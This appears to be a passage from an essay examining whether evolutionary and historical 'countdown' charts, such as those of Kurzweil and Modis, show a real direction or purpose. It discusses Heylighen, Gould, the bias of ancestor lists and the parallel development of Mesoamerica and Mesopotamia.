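Defenders of the charts can reply that a regularity need not imply a purpose. Rivers, for example, flow to the sea without one. Heylighen makes this reply most clearly, arguing that variation and selection give evolution a direction although nobody plans it, and that errors and setbacks are part of the process. The biologist Stanley Salthe, who contributed to the volume Vidal edited, goes further and defends final causes, or explanations in terms of ends, as useful in the study of complex systems.

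The reply works better for Heylighen than for Kurzweil, who chose the word "destiny". It also supports only a trend towards complexity, not the timetable on which the charts depend. Even that trend may not require a drive towards complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose criticism Heylighen rejects, argued that life started out about as simple as it could be, so random change was bound to produce some more complex forms, while most living things remained bacteria. Steinhart, who is sympathetic to both Teilhard and Kurzweil, concludes that past epochs can at most make the fifth and sixth probable.

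### A list of ancestors ends with the person who makes it

Part of the direction in these charts comes from whose history the compilers chose to tell. A countdown can also be made for cows, as in Myers's example, and a list of our own ancestors' milestones must end with us, whatever drove evolution. Similarly, a family tree leads to the person who traces it, but nobody concludes that an ancestor farming in 1600 was working towards that person's birth.

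Modis's canonical list is selective about human history as well as biology. Most of its later milestones, such as Greek democracy, the fall of Rome and the Renaissance, led to the compiler's own society, just as the early apes led to his species. An Inca historian would have picked other events and ended with the Inca empire.

Kurzweil accepts this kind of reasoning in physics. He remarks that the laws of nature look exactly right for the evolution of information, and mentions the anthropic principle as one explanation, since only a universe that allowed people to evolve could contain anyone to ask about its laws. The same reasoning applies to milestones, because anyone able to draw a countdown chart will have a past that led to such charts.

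A real trend towards technology would produce the same list, so this does not show that the direction is an illusion. Comparing societies that developed separately is a better test. The peoples of the Americas lost contact with Eurasia more than 10,000 years ago, yet farming, large towns and writing appeared in Mesoamerica in the same order as in Mesopotamia, although writing came more than two thousand years later. That is good evidence for a regularity that does not require a purpose. The same test cannot be applied to the step from animals to a species that builds computers, because it has happened only once on Earth.
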